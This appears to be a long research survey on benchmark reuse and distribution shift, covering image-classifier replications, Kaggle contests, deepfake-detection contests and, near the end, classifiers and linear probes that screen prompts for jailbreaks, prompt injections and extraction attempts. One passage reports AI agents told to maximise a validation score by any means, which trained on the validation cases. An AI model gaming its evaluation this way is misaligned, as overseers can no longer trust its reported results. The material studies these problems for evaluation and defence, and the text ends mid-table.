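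Checking instructions on the tasks used to develop them can prove little. SkillGen, a rival method in the same study, accepted new instructions because they produced a net gain of one solved task out of the 200 used to develop them. On 200 new tasks, the agent passed 27.5% with the instructions and 27.7% without any. Its pass rate on the development tasks had been above 50%, but most of the drop came from a difference in the tasks, because the development set mixed two kinds of spreadsheet task and the new set contained only one of them.

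### Conditions for a repair to transfer

Across these experiments, the variety of failure types mattered more than the number of cases. Training on more than a thousand HateCheck sentences did not help BERT with unfamiliar classes in the suite, and training on the first round of invented hate speech did not help with the fourth round. The training data also has to include harmless cases that look like each failure, or the model may learn a shortcut. Adding a few dozen innocent messages with spaced-out letters might have prevented the error on the scholarship tweet.

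Renewing the cases helped as well, though part of the benefit came from asking people to fool a model at all. When Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model on each of their three collections, it was right 83.1% of the time after training on ordinary statements, 84.6% after training on statements written to fool a fixed model, and 85.8% after training on statements written to fool updated models. Renewal also gives builders a fresh test each round if they score the current detector before training on the new cases. That test covers only the failures the writers think of, so it does not replace a sample of the failure types the detector will meet in use.

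Mixing ordinary data into training preserved existing abilities but did not extend repairs to new classes, as the Wikipedia results show. Testing on ordinary data can reveal damage, provided the test includes harmless cases close to the repaired ones. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) found in *PatchBench* that one method for making a language model refuse dangerous requests lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by only 0.07 points, while the share of similar but harmless requests that it did not refuse fell from 97% to 71%.

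## Image classifiers and Kaggle contests: when reusing a test set did little harm

In most of the cases so far, distribution shift explains the lost performance better than reuse does. Researchers have also looked for the effect of reuse where it should be large. For about a decade, teams tuned image classifiers on the same few public test sets, and some machine-learning contests have drawn tens of thousands of entries, all scored on the same hidden cases. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, statisticians advised locking test sets in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet, and the resulting benchmarks worked even though they "shouldn't have".

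### Two rebuilt test sets

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, and 10,000 of them form the test set. Its images come from Tiny Images, an archive of 80 million images sorted by search keyword. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set of about 2,000 images from the same archive. They traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword so that they could match the mix of keywords within each class. The most common keyword for airplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber", so a different mix would have meant different kinds of airplane. One researcher picked about 9,000 candidates under the original labelling instructions, and another removed the unclear ones. They ran no classifier on the new images until they had finished the set.

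A year later, Recht and colleagues did the same for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 images that researchers use as a test set. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from the period when ImageNet's makers collected theirs, paid at least ten online workers to check each picture, and kept ten pictures per class.

They tested more than 30 existing models on the new CIFAR-10 images and 66 on the new ImageNet images. Every model did worse than on the old images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are some of the results:

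| Test set | Model | Old images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (no deep learning) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old one:

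CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%
ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19, so both slopes are clearly above one. A model that was one point better on the old CIFAR-10 images was about 1.7 points better on the new ones.

### What the slope rules out

Adaptive overfitting would produce a slope below one. Suppose a later model scores four points higher than an earlier one on the old images, but one of those points comes from tuning to quirks of the old set. On equally difficult new images, its lead would shrink to three points, giving a slope of 0.75. Recht and colleagues found slopes above one instead, so they attribute most of the drop to distribution shift.

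A slope above one does not by itself rule out a small amount of overfitting, because harder images can also spread the models apart. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill. If the new images are harder by a constant amount, then

new accuracy = Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(old accuracy) − shift),

where Φ is the bell-curve function from the earlier calculations and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse. A shift of 0.45 reproduces all three CIFAR-10 rows in the table to within half a point. Now suppose one point of the best model's 98.4% had come from overfitting. The same shift would then leave it with about 93.2% on the new images. Its lead over ResNet-110 would still have grown, from 4.9 points to about eight, so the slope would still be above one. But the best model actually scored 95.5%, with a confidence interval from 94.5%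 to 96.4%. The closeness of old and new models to a single shift is therefore better evidence against overfitting than the slope is.

On ImageNet, the shift is 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for the best model. That difference corresponds to about 1.5 points of the best model's accuracy. It could come from some overfitting, from a wider range of difficulty in the new images, or partly from chance.

The comparison would still miss overfitting that affects every model equally, and Fregonara and colleagues have since measured an effect of this kind. They trained 36,000 models and, for each type of model, compared the version that scored best on the test set with the version that scored best on separate validation data. Choosing the version by its test score raised scores by similar amounts across model types. On CIFAR-10, however, the increase was only 0.1 to 0.2 points, far too small to explain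 drops of 3 to 15 points.

### Why the new images were harder

To see how much the choice of images mattered, Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of Flickr pictures. They sorted the pictures by selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed its class. In their measurements, the original ImageNet images averaged a selection frequency of 0.71.

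| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy varied by 14 points across the three sets, although the researchers had checked the labels in all of them. The matched version, which gives the main result, should have been as easy as the original, but it was the hardest of the three.

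Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this puzzle to noise in the selection frequencies. With only about ten workers per picture, a measured frequency can easily be too high or too low. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out confusing pictures, but the Flickr pool still contained many. A Flickr picture that scored 0.75 was therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same score to be a poor picture whose score was too high by chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with trick coins that always land heads. After ten flips each, a few fair coins will also show ten heads, but they will not keep landing heads on later flips.

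They then had 40 workers look at each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, which were meant to match, so the new set was harder. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. Reuse may account for some of that remainder, but so may other differences between the two sets. The gap in selection frequency is an example of the regressional effect, because the researchers who rebuilt the test set had selected pictures using a noisy measure.

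### Public and private scores in 120 contests

Splitting a test set at random avoids the need to find new cases that are equally hard. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, divides each contest's test cases into a public part and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for all the cases without knowing which part a case belongs to. They see only their public score during the contest, and the private score decides the winner at the end. If the division is random, distribution shift doesn't contribute to the difference between the public and private scores, which reflects only adaptive overfitting and sampling noise.

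*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 entries. For each of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the researchers subtracted private from public accuracy and averaged the difference over all entries. The average was within about two points of zero in 29 contests, and positive and negative averages were about equally common. Widespread overfitting would have made most of the averages positive.

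An average over all entries can hide overfitting in the best ones, which entrants have usually tuned the most, so Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top tenth. Of the four contests scored on accuracy that had the most entries, two showed little sign of a gap between public and private scores. In another, which had 24,532 entries, public scores were about one point higher than private scores, and in the fourth they were about one point lower.

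A more sensitive test showed a pattern consistent with mild overfitting. In several contests, public and private scores differed more often than a random division of the cases would explain, and this was more common among top entries than among each team's first entry. But with hundreds of thousands of test cases, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and the test treated entries as independent when many were probably similar. The other 86 contests, scored by AUC and other measures, had results similar to those of the accuracy contests, although the available data did not allow error bars.

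Larger gaps appeared in five accuracy contests, all with unusual test sets:

- One had a division that was not properly random.
- One had about 4,000 test cases, but they were brain recordings from only seven people.
- One had only 90 public test cases.
- Two had only 209 and 100 private test cases.

With 90 cases and a true accuracy of 80%, luck alone typically moves a score by about four percentage points. In these five contests, the gap was smaller among the very best entries, whereas overfitting should make it larger, so Roelofs and colleagues do not count these contests as examples of overfitting. They suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

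Like SpamAssassin's random tenth, the private part of a Kaggle test set can't show how well an entry would do on data from other sources. That limitation became the main issue in Kaggle's deepfake contest.

### Why reuse did so little harm

The vote of random lists shows that a few hundred scores can be enough to inflate a result badly. Researchers have proposed several reasons why ordinary development does not have this effect.

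**Models make similar errors.** *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared the 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted the images on which both were right or both were wrong. This happened on 85% of images, compared with about 62% if the models had made mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

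Images on which two models are both right or both wrong cannot give either one a lucky lead. If two models have equal true accuracy and agree in this sense on a share η of n cases, the typical size of a lucky difference between their scores is

√((1 − η) / n).

For 50,000 images, this is 0.28 points at 62% agreement and 0.17 points at 85%. Mania and colleagues used the same idea to calculate how many models one can test before any score is likely to be off by more than a point. For models chosen in advance, the standard calculation gives about 257,000, and accounting for similarity gives about four times as many. The problem is harder when developers use earlier scores to choose later models, because the calculation must then cover every model they might have tried if the scores had been different. Even so, models from an automated search that used such feedback were very similar, agreeing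 on about 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images.

**Many classes leave less room to fit noise.** Learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer when there are two classes, but leaves 999 possibilities when there are 1,000. Feldman and colleagues deliberately tried to overfit ImageNet, starting from a model with 75.1% accuracy and using 5,200 test scores. They gained 0.42 points when they used the model's own probabilities for all 1,000 classes. Changing answers only on the 10,000 images where the model was least confident raised the gain to 1.44 points, and also limiting each choice to the model's two most likely classes raised it to 3.0. By comparison, voting with 5,200 lists of random answers on 50,000 two-class cases would raise the score by about ten points, even with no prior knowledge.

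The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because forty of the Kaggle contests used AUC, a measure designed for two-class problems, and they also showed little overfitting.

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers mostly respond when a model clearly beats the previous best and ignore the exact scores of the rest, which greatly reduces what they can learn about the test cases. Suppose a developer tries 50 models and learns only whether each one sets a new record. If seven do, the first model must be one of them, and there are about 14 million ways to arrange the other six records among the remaining 49 models. That is far fewer than the number of possible sequences of 50 exact scores.

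Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this explanation with AI agents in place of developers. The agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus, repeatedly wrote and revised training programs for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Some saw every model's exact score on the validation set, while others learned only whether each score was a new record. The second group did as well or slightly better on held-out data in all eight tasks, so the agents did not need the exact scores. Even when agents saw exact scores, validation and held-out results stayed close over up to several hundred attempts.

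The winning strategies were also easy to describe. Bertran and colleagues had a language model summarize each one in at most 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, which leaves little room for details about individual test cases. A fresh agent received the summary and the training data, but not the validation data. At 38 of 41 stages, its model scored no more than 5% worse in relative terms than the original.

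These explanations can all be true at once. Recht and colleagues saw little in their results to favour one over another. The later experiments show that each protection exists, but not how much of the overall result it explains.

### Language models: many scores and leaked answers

Benchmarks for language models often report separate scores for mathematics, law, translation and other tasks. Responding only to record scores offers less protection here, because many more models can be the best at something. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that, for a fixed number of tasks, the number of test cases needed for reliable scores grows only with the logarithm of the number of models tried. If the number of tasks also grows with that logarithm, and users can weight the tasks freely, the number of test cases needed can grow with the square root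 of the number of models.

Allouah and Duchi demonstrated the danger of reusing test questions on four real benchmarks. They created thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two language models, submitted the rules for scoring, and combined the promising ones by majority vote. When the benchmark released a result only for a new record in the overall score, the combined rule ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials on average. The figure was 95.2% when the benchmark also released the task scores of any rule that no earlier rule had matched or beaten on every task. This was a deliberate attack with 2,048 to 32,768 submissions per benchmark, and they leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

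Leaked test data can do far more damage, even when no one reuses test scores. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small "cheating" models built to exploit public test data. One version of BART, a small language model from 2019, beat the top public leaderboard score on nine of ten tests from the HELM Lite benchmark. On legal questions it scored 99.9%, while the leaderboard's best model scored 75.7%. Hiding the test cases prevents this kind of cheating, but not adaptive overfitting.

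Leakage can also undermine studies of test-set reuse. If Claude had seen the validation data during its training, limiting the feedback would not have limited what the agents knew. Bertran and colleagues reduced this risk by forbidding agents to load pretrained models in tasks such as ImageNet. They point out that the agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model. However, they acknowledge that only newly collected data would settle the question.

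### How much of this applies to a list of failures

Detectors usually have only two classes, and their builders may have a few hundred recorded failures instead of 50,000 test images. The experiments by Fregonara and colleagues come closer to these conditions. They included three two-class language tasks with between 2,767 and 9,594 examples in total, which the researchers divided into training, validation and test sets. For each type of model, they tried only 30 random combinations of settings:

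| Task | Classes | Examples in total | Inflation from choosing on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | 2 | 2,767 | 1.3 to 2.8 points |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 2 | 4,076 | 1.0 to 1.6 points |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 2 | 9,594 | 0.2 to 0.9 points |
| Which digit does a signal represent? (MNIST-1D) | 10 | 4,000 | 0.7 to 1.6 points |
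| What does a picture show? (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 60,000 | 0.1 to 0.2 points |

Inflation was similar in the ten-class digit task and the two-class task of about the same size, so the number of examples seems to have mattered more than the number of classes. The comparison is rough because the models were also much less accurate on the digits. Random search is a mild form of reuse because it picks each new combination without using earlier scores. Fregonara and colleagues expect that methods guided by earlier scores, including tuning by hand, could produce larger gaps.

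The most reassuring result from Fregonara and colleagues was that rankings barely changed when they chose every model by its test-set score. But builders who repair a detector usually choose the new version by its score on the failure list and compare it with an old version they did not choose that way. When Fregonara and colleagues gave this advantage to only one model at a time, 18 of the 40 models moved up in the rankings.

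Similarity between versions also gives less protection when the test set is a list of failures. Suppose two equally good versions of a spam filter disagree on 5% of ordinary mail. On 1,000 ordinary messages, the formula above gives a typical lucky difference of 0.7 points. A list of recorded failures leaves out the easy messages that every version classifies correctly, so the two versions might disagree on half of it. With 100 such failures, the typical lucky difference is 7 points.

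Restricting the feedback doesn't make up for so few cases either. With 5,000 validation cases, Bertran and colleagues' bound guarantees that the final score of the developer with 50 attempts and seven records is within 4.7 points of the true value. With 200 cases, it allows an error of more than 23 points. The actual error would probably be much smaller, but the guarantee would be too loose to be useful.

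The biggest difference is that builders who write fixes by hand look at the individual cases. Kaggle entrants never saw the test labels. Image researchers could look up theirs, but they normally used the test images to compare models, not to train them. Bertran and colleagues tested agents that had full access to the validation cases and instructions to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 stages, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one, often because the agents had trained on the validation cases. These conditions were extreme, and in several tasks the researchers also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels to reward memorizing. Still, the same kind of agent showed no visible overfitting when it received only scores.

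## Deepfake detection: contest winners on videos from the internet

The private part of a Kaggle test set usually comes from the same source as the public part. Facebook's 2020 deepfake contest on Kaggle was an exception because half of its final test set came from the internet. On that half, the winning detector scored only slightly better than an entry that gave every video a 50% chance of being fake.

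### A final test set in two halves

A deepfake, in this contest, was a video in which software had replaced one person's face with another's. For the DeepFake Detection Challenge, Facebook hired actors to talk on camera in ordinary indoor and outdoor settings and swapped their faces. Most of the swaps came from autoencoders, the type of neural network behind most public deepfakes at the time. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, describe these groups of ten-second clips:

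| Clips | Number | People shown | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119,154 | 486 actors | Entrants trained detectors on them |
| Public test | 4,000 | 214 other actors | Scores on the leaderboard during the contest |
| Final test, contest-style half | 5,000 | 260 other actors | Final ranking |
| Final test, internet half | 5,000 | People in videos found online | Final ranking |

About 84% of the training clips were fake, compared with half of the clips in each test set. The organisers also altered most of the contest-style test clips, for example by blurring them or laying text over them. They put the logos of deepfake YouTube channels on genuine clips only, to expose detectors that had been trained on YouTube data against the rules. The 2,114 teams submitted programs, so they never saw the final clips.

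For each clip, an entry gave the probability that it was fake. The contest ranked entries by log loss:

log loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer)

Lower scores are better. An entry that always answers 50% scores −ln(0.5) = 0.69 on any clips. Assigning 90% probability to the correct answer scores 0.11 on a clip, but assigning 90% to the wrong answer scores 2.30. An entry that is always 90% sure and is right 73% of the time also scores about 0.69. A detector that scores near 0.69 may have no skill, or it may have some skill but too much confidence.

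About 40% of the entries did worse than 0.69 on the final set. These are the five best:

| Team | Contest-style half | Internet half | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.198 | 0.661 | 0.428 |
| WM | 0.179 | 0.681 | 0.428 |
| NTechLab | 0.170 | 0.704 | 0.435 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.188 | 0.683 | 0.435 |
| The Medics | 0.216 | 0.662 | 0.437 |

A detector that always gave the correct answer a probability of 82% would get a log loss of 0.198, and one that always gave it 52% would get 0.661. NTechLab had the best score of the five on the contest-style half, but on the internet half it would have done better by always answering 50%.

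### Reuse of the leaderboard or narrow development cases

Nobody received a score on either half of the final set until the contest was over, so reuse of the leaderboard can't explain why the winner's loss was 0.46 higher on one half than on the other. Reuse would appear as a gap between the public score and the score on the contest-style half, which had the same kind of clips with new actors. Log loss can't go below zero, so even a perfect public score would have been only 0.198 better than the winner's score on that half. If the public set and the contest-style half were about equally hard, reuse inflated the winner's public score by less than half of the gap between the halves, and probably by much less.

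With 5,000 clips in each half, sampling noise can't explain the gap either, so the cause must be mostly distribution shift. The collection was probably too narrow from the start. The internet videos were already in circulation when the contest ended, and the organisers had chosen swapping methods that were popular at the time, so videos on the internet had had little time to change.

The leaderboard could not show how well detectors worked on internet videos, since all its clips were contest-style. It may even have made detectors worse on those videos by rewarding shortcuts that work on every contest-style clip. Such shortcuts would raise the public score and the final score on contest-style clips equally, so they would not count as adaptive overfitting.

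Dolhansky and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that training on their data produces detectors that generalize to real deepfakes and can help an analyst. The best AUC on the internet half was 0.734, well above chance, and entries that did better on one half tended to do better on the other. However, many entries did no better than guessing, so part of this correlation may only reflect the difference between detectors that worked and those that didn't.

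The top five teams' order on one half is almost the reverse of their order on the other. This is weak evidence against transfer, because these teams are in the table for having nearly the same average over both halves. If two teams have the same average, the one that is better on one half must be worse on the other.

About half of the internet clips were fake. With the winner's threshold set to catch a tenth of those fakes, its precision (the share of flagged clips that were fake) was 98%. With the threshold set to catch nine tenths, precision was only 54%. This suggests such a detector could pick out a few clear fakes but could not screen a large collection. Dolhansky and colleagues add that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake in realistic conditions, which would make precision far lower.

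### The winners on newer fakes

A year later, a contest called the DeepFake Game Competition (DFGC) set makers of fakes against makers of detectors. Its organisers also tested the two best detectors from 2020, and Peng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *DFGC 2021*, report these AUCs:

| Test material | 2020 winner | 2020 runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Contest-style clips from 2020 | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Internet clips from 2020 | 0.717 | 0.724 |
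| Celeb-DF, a separate collection of celebrity face swaps | 0.904 | 0.950 |
| Fakes from the 2021 contest | 0.682 | 0.696 |

The high scores on Celeb-DF show that the 2020 detectors could handle an unfamiliar collection. Celeb-DF's fakes were made with an autoencoder, as were most of the fakes in the detectors' training data. The 2021 contestants had to make new versions of 1,000 specified frames from the Celeb-DF test videos, so the people and settings stayed the same while the fakes changed. AUC fell by 22 points for the winner and 25 for the runner-up.

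Nearly all the contestants used newer swapping methods, and many also added adversarial noise, small pixel changes calculated to mislead a detector. The results don't separate the effects of the two. The contest also used single frames, whereas the 2020 detectors were built to judge videos. Even so, most of this drop probably comes from new fakes and deliberate evasion, examples of which the 2020 teams could not have collected. The separate drop to about 0.72 on internet clips had already appeared in 2020.

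The detectors that won in 2021 had a different weakness. In the last of three detection rounds, teams tuned their detectors against the same leaderboard that decided the final ranking. Each team could submit up to ten times a day, and together they made 1,050 submissions. The best AUC, 0.94, was therefore measured on cases used during development. On the contest-style clips from 2020, no detector from that round exceeded 0.682, and the correlation between AUCs on the two sets was only 0.065. Peng and colleagues observe that detectors could do well when their makers worked out the opponents' methods through repeated tries. The rules also restricted training to Celeb-DF data, so the detectors might have transferred badly even without feedback from the leaderboard.

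The second edition makes it easier to separate reuse from narrow data, because it had three test sets. As Peng, Xiang and colleagues (2022) describe in *DFGC 2022*, teams could submit twice a day to a leaderboard based on a public set. The organisers then ran the finalists' programs on two hidden sets. One had fakes by the same methods but of different people, and the other came from face-swapping apps and YouTube. These are some of the AUCs:

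| Detector | Public set | Hidden set, new people | Hidden set, apps and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| HanChen (overall winner) | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.896 |
| xwj (best on the public set) | 0.962 | 0.918 | 0.721 |
| walk_at_zoo (best on new people) | 0.960 | 0.931 | 0.451 |
| jiachenlei (lowest on the public set) | 0.867 | 0.875 | 0.874 |
| Average of all eight finalists | 0.935 | 0.894 | 0.774 |

AUC fell by an average of four points between the public set and videos of new people, and by another 12 points on videos from apps and YouTube. Reuse or chance could each explain some of the four-point drop, since each of the first two sets showed only 20 people. The organisers also had the top three teams retrain their detectors three times, and the best retrained version of each came within two points of its leaderboard score. The organisers attributed the shortfall to randomness in training and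 to the leaderboard keeping only each team's best result, which favours lucky versions.

The 12 points lost come from distribution shift, and the loss varied widely between detectors. The detector walk_at_zoo did best on new people but was worse than chance on the apps and YouTube set, where it flagged 83% of the genuine clips as fake. Most of that set showed scenes from films and television, which look quite different from actors recorded indoors. The detector jiachenlei, which had the lowest public score of the eight, lost nothing and came second on the apps and YouTube set.

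### Suspected fakes from 2024

The contests supplied most of their fakes to order. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, instead collected material that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024, either on social media or by sending it to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The team ran nine open-source detectors on it without retraining them:

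| Material | AUC on the detectors' original test data | AUC on the 2024 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Video (three detectors) | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 |
| Audio (three detectors) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 |
| Images (three detectors) | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 |

The detectors would do better on an average upload than these drops suggest. People often sent material to TrueMedia.org because they could not tell whether it was real, so its collection contains more hard cases, both real and fake, than earlier collections.

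To find out what else had gone wrong, Chandra and colleagues looked for kinds of video on which the detectors were less accurate than on the rest. They then retrained the detectors on 60% of the collection and repeated the comparison on the other 40%:

| Kind of video | Accuracy gap before retraining | Accuracy gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently made by a diffusion model | 21.3% | 5.4% |
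| Some faces fake, others real | 31% | 16.9% |
| Changes outside the face | 17.4% | 35.5% |

Part of the loss in performance came from a change in how fakes are made. Diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, are a newer technology, and detectors built on older fakes had been trained on little of their output. Adding a modest number of examples closed most of the gap.

The other two rows point to faults in the original development, since it takes no new technology to put one fake face among several real ones or to alter an object in the background. Chandra and colleagues explain that most video detectors are built on the assumptions that a fake is fake throughout and that only the face is changed. Retraining did not remove these assumptions, and the gap for changes outside the face even grew, perhaps because retraining helped more with the other videos.

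Retraining raised the best video detector's AUC from 0.63 to 0.82, and its accuracy after retraining was 75%. The best commercial video detector had an AUC of 0.79 and an accuracy of 78%. Chandra and colleagues estimate from disagreements among their labellers that a trained analyst would be right at least 90% of the time. The retrained detector was tested on held-out cases from the same collection, so its score doesn't show how well it would detect fakes from 2025.

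### How much is due to newer methods?

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London came closer to measuring the effect of newer methods alone. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, used two versions of DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake webcam videos. The first version came out in August 2024, and its makers generated the second in April 2025. Both have the same format, but they share no people and none of the exact programs that made the fakes. The team trained a detector on each version and tested it on both:

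| Training version | Test version | AUC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2024 | 99.7% | 98.7% | 2.7% |
| 2024 | 2025 | 90.2% | 64.2% | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 2025 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| 2025 | 2024 | 94.5% | 97.8% | 24.2% |

A detector trained on the newer fakes lost about five points of AUC on the older ones, while a detector trained on the older fakes lost about nine and a half on the newer ones. If the newer fakes were simply harder, the first detector should have had no trouble with the older ones. Roughly half of the loss from old to new may therefore come from any unfamiliar people and programs, and the rest from fakes that were better or more varied. The 2025 version also included a new kind of fake, a talking video made from a single photograph.

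Richings and colleagues also tested whether to update an old detector or start again. When they had new videos of only a few dozen people, updating the 2024 detector worked better. With 100 people or more, starting from a general image classifier that had never been trained on deepfakes worked better. With half of the new training data, the detector built from the general classifier reached an F1 of 81.2% on the single-photograph fakes, compared with 61.7% for the updated 2024 detector. The old detector's training on earlier fakes seems to have made the new kind harder to learn.

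Tests on new generators often change something else as well. In *ESDD 2026*, Yin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report the organisers' own results from a contest on detecting fake environmental sounds, such as gunshots and alarms. They give equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly rejects. Their better detector's rate was 0.1% on familiar generators and 13.2% on unseen ones, and they attribute the difference to the generators. However, the real recordings in the second test also came from different collections, so some of the errors may be unrelated to how the fakes were made.

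### A contest with one submission

The organisers of a 2026 contest at the NTIRE computer-vision workshop took unusual care to prevent reuse of the test images. Entrants had to recognise fake faces in images that the organisers had degraded in ways such as adding noise, blur and compression. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers released the 1,000 test images, without labels, only 24 hours before the contest ended, and that each team could submit once. In case someone had labelled those images by hand, the organisers then ran the leading programs on another 1,000 images that nobody outside the organising team had seen.

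The ranking of the seven teams tested on both sets hardly changed. The first-place team fell to third, and the other six kept their order. AUC fell by an average of 3.8 points. It fell from 0.922 to 0.917 for the eventual winner and from 0.923 to 0.869 for the team it overtook. On sets of this size, chance typically moves an AUC near 0.9 by about one point, so chance could explain the winner's drop but not the other team's.

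A likely reason for the larger drops is that the second set added one more way of making fakes and two more kinds of degradation. Feedback from the test scores can't explain them, because no team could use its score to make changes. Hopf and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had trained on the test images. The result is weak evidence of how the detectors would perform on videos from the internet, though, because the images in both sets came from the same collection of face videos.

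### A detector that its makers keep retraining

One response to fakes that keep changing is to keep changing the detector. The company BitMind sells a detector built this way, and two of its staff evaluated it in July 2026. Their paper, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026), describes an open competition with cash-like rewards in which some participants submit detectors and others generate fakes. The makers of fakes earn more when they fool the current detectors. BitMind uses the winning detectors and the new fakes to build its product, and periodically freezes a version.

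Miyachi and Uys first tested successive versions of a detector on fixed sets of recent images and videos. Between November 2025 and April 2026, AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 on images and from 0.864 to 0.936 on videos. Only the later versions had trained on output from the generators in these sets, so the comparison measures how fast retraining catches up with known generators, not how well a new version handles unknown ones. The versions may also have differed in design, so newer data may not account for the whole gain.

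They also ran the April version on fakes that participants had generated in late June and early July, more than two months after BitMind froze it. It caught 92.3% of 16,068 images and 80.0% of 17,039 videos, and neither figure fell noticeably over the three weeks. The test included no genuine images or videos, so it gives no false positive rate. The fakes were new, but they came from the same competition that supplies BitMind's training data, so the test doesn't show how well the detector handles fakes from other sources.

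On the videos that Chandra and colleagues collected in 2024, the same version did less well at the same threshold, catching 58% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 14% of the genuine videos. The drop is probably due in part to the change of source and to the large share of hard cases among videos that people had flagged. Newer generation methods can't be the reason, because these fakes were older than the ones it caught 80% of the time. When Miyachi and Uys set the threshold to flag only 1% of the genuine videos, the detector caught 24% of the fakes. Its AUC was 0.822, still slightly higher than that of the best commercial detector in the original study (0.79) and equal to that of the open-source detector that Chandra and colleagues retrained on part of the collection.

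## Malicious-prompt classifiers: near-perfect scores that fall on an unseen source

Companies that build products on language models often use a classifier to screen text before the model acts on it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, lists four kinds of malicious input that such a classifier should catch:

- harmful requests, which ask for dangerous or illegal help,
- jailbreaks, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules,
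- prompt injections, which plant instructions in an email, web page or other material so that the model follows them instead of its user's, and
- extraction attempts, which aim to obtain hidden information such as a password.

Developers of malicious-prompt classifiers have reported AUCs above 0.99. Fomin also got scores that high, but they dropped sharply when the test prompts came from a dataset left out of the training data. Fomin had enough public datasets to hold out each one in turn, while the deepfake researchers could test on only a few outside sources.

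### Linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token by a list of numbers called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one of these lists and estimates the probability that the prompt is malicious:

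probability = σ(w<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>4096</sub>h<sub>4096</sub> + b)

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training changes only the weights and the constant, not the language model. For Llama, Fomin took the activations from the final layer at the last token of the user's message, where they can reflect everything that came before.

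Probes add little computation because the language model computes the activations anyway. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, put the addition at roughly a millionth of the computation a second language model would need to check the same prompt.

A probe with thousands of weights can easily pick up the habits of one dataset. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one collection of harmless prompts and one of malicious prompts. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same two collections but was far lower on malicious prompts from elsewhere. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

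| Source of malicious training prompts | Held-out prompts, same sources | Harmless prompts, new source (Dolly) | Malicious prompts, new source (HarmBench) | Malicious prompts, new source (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
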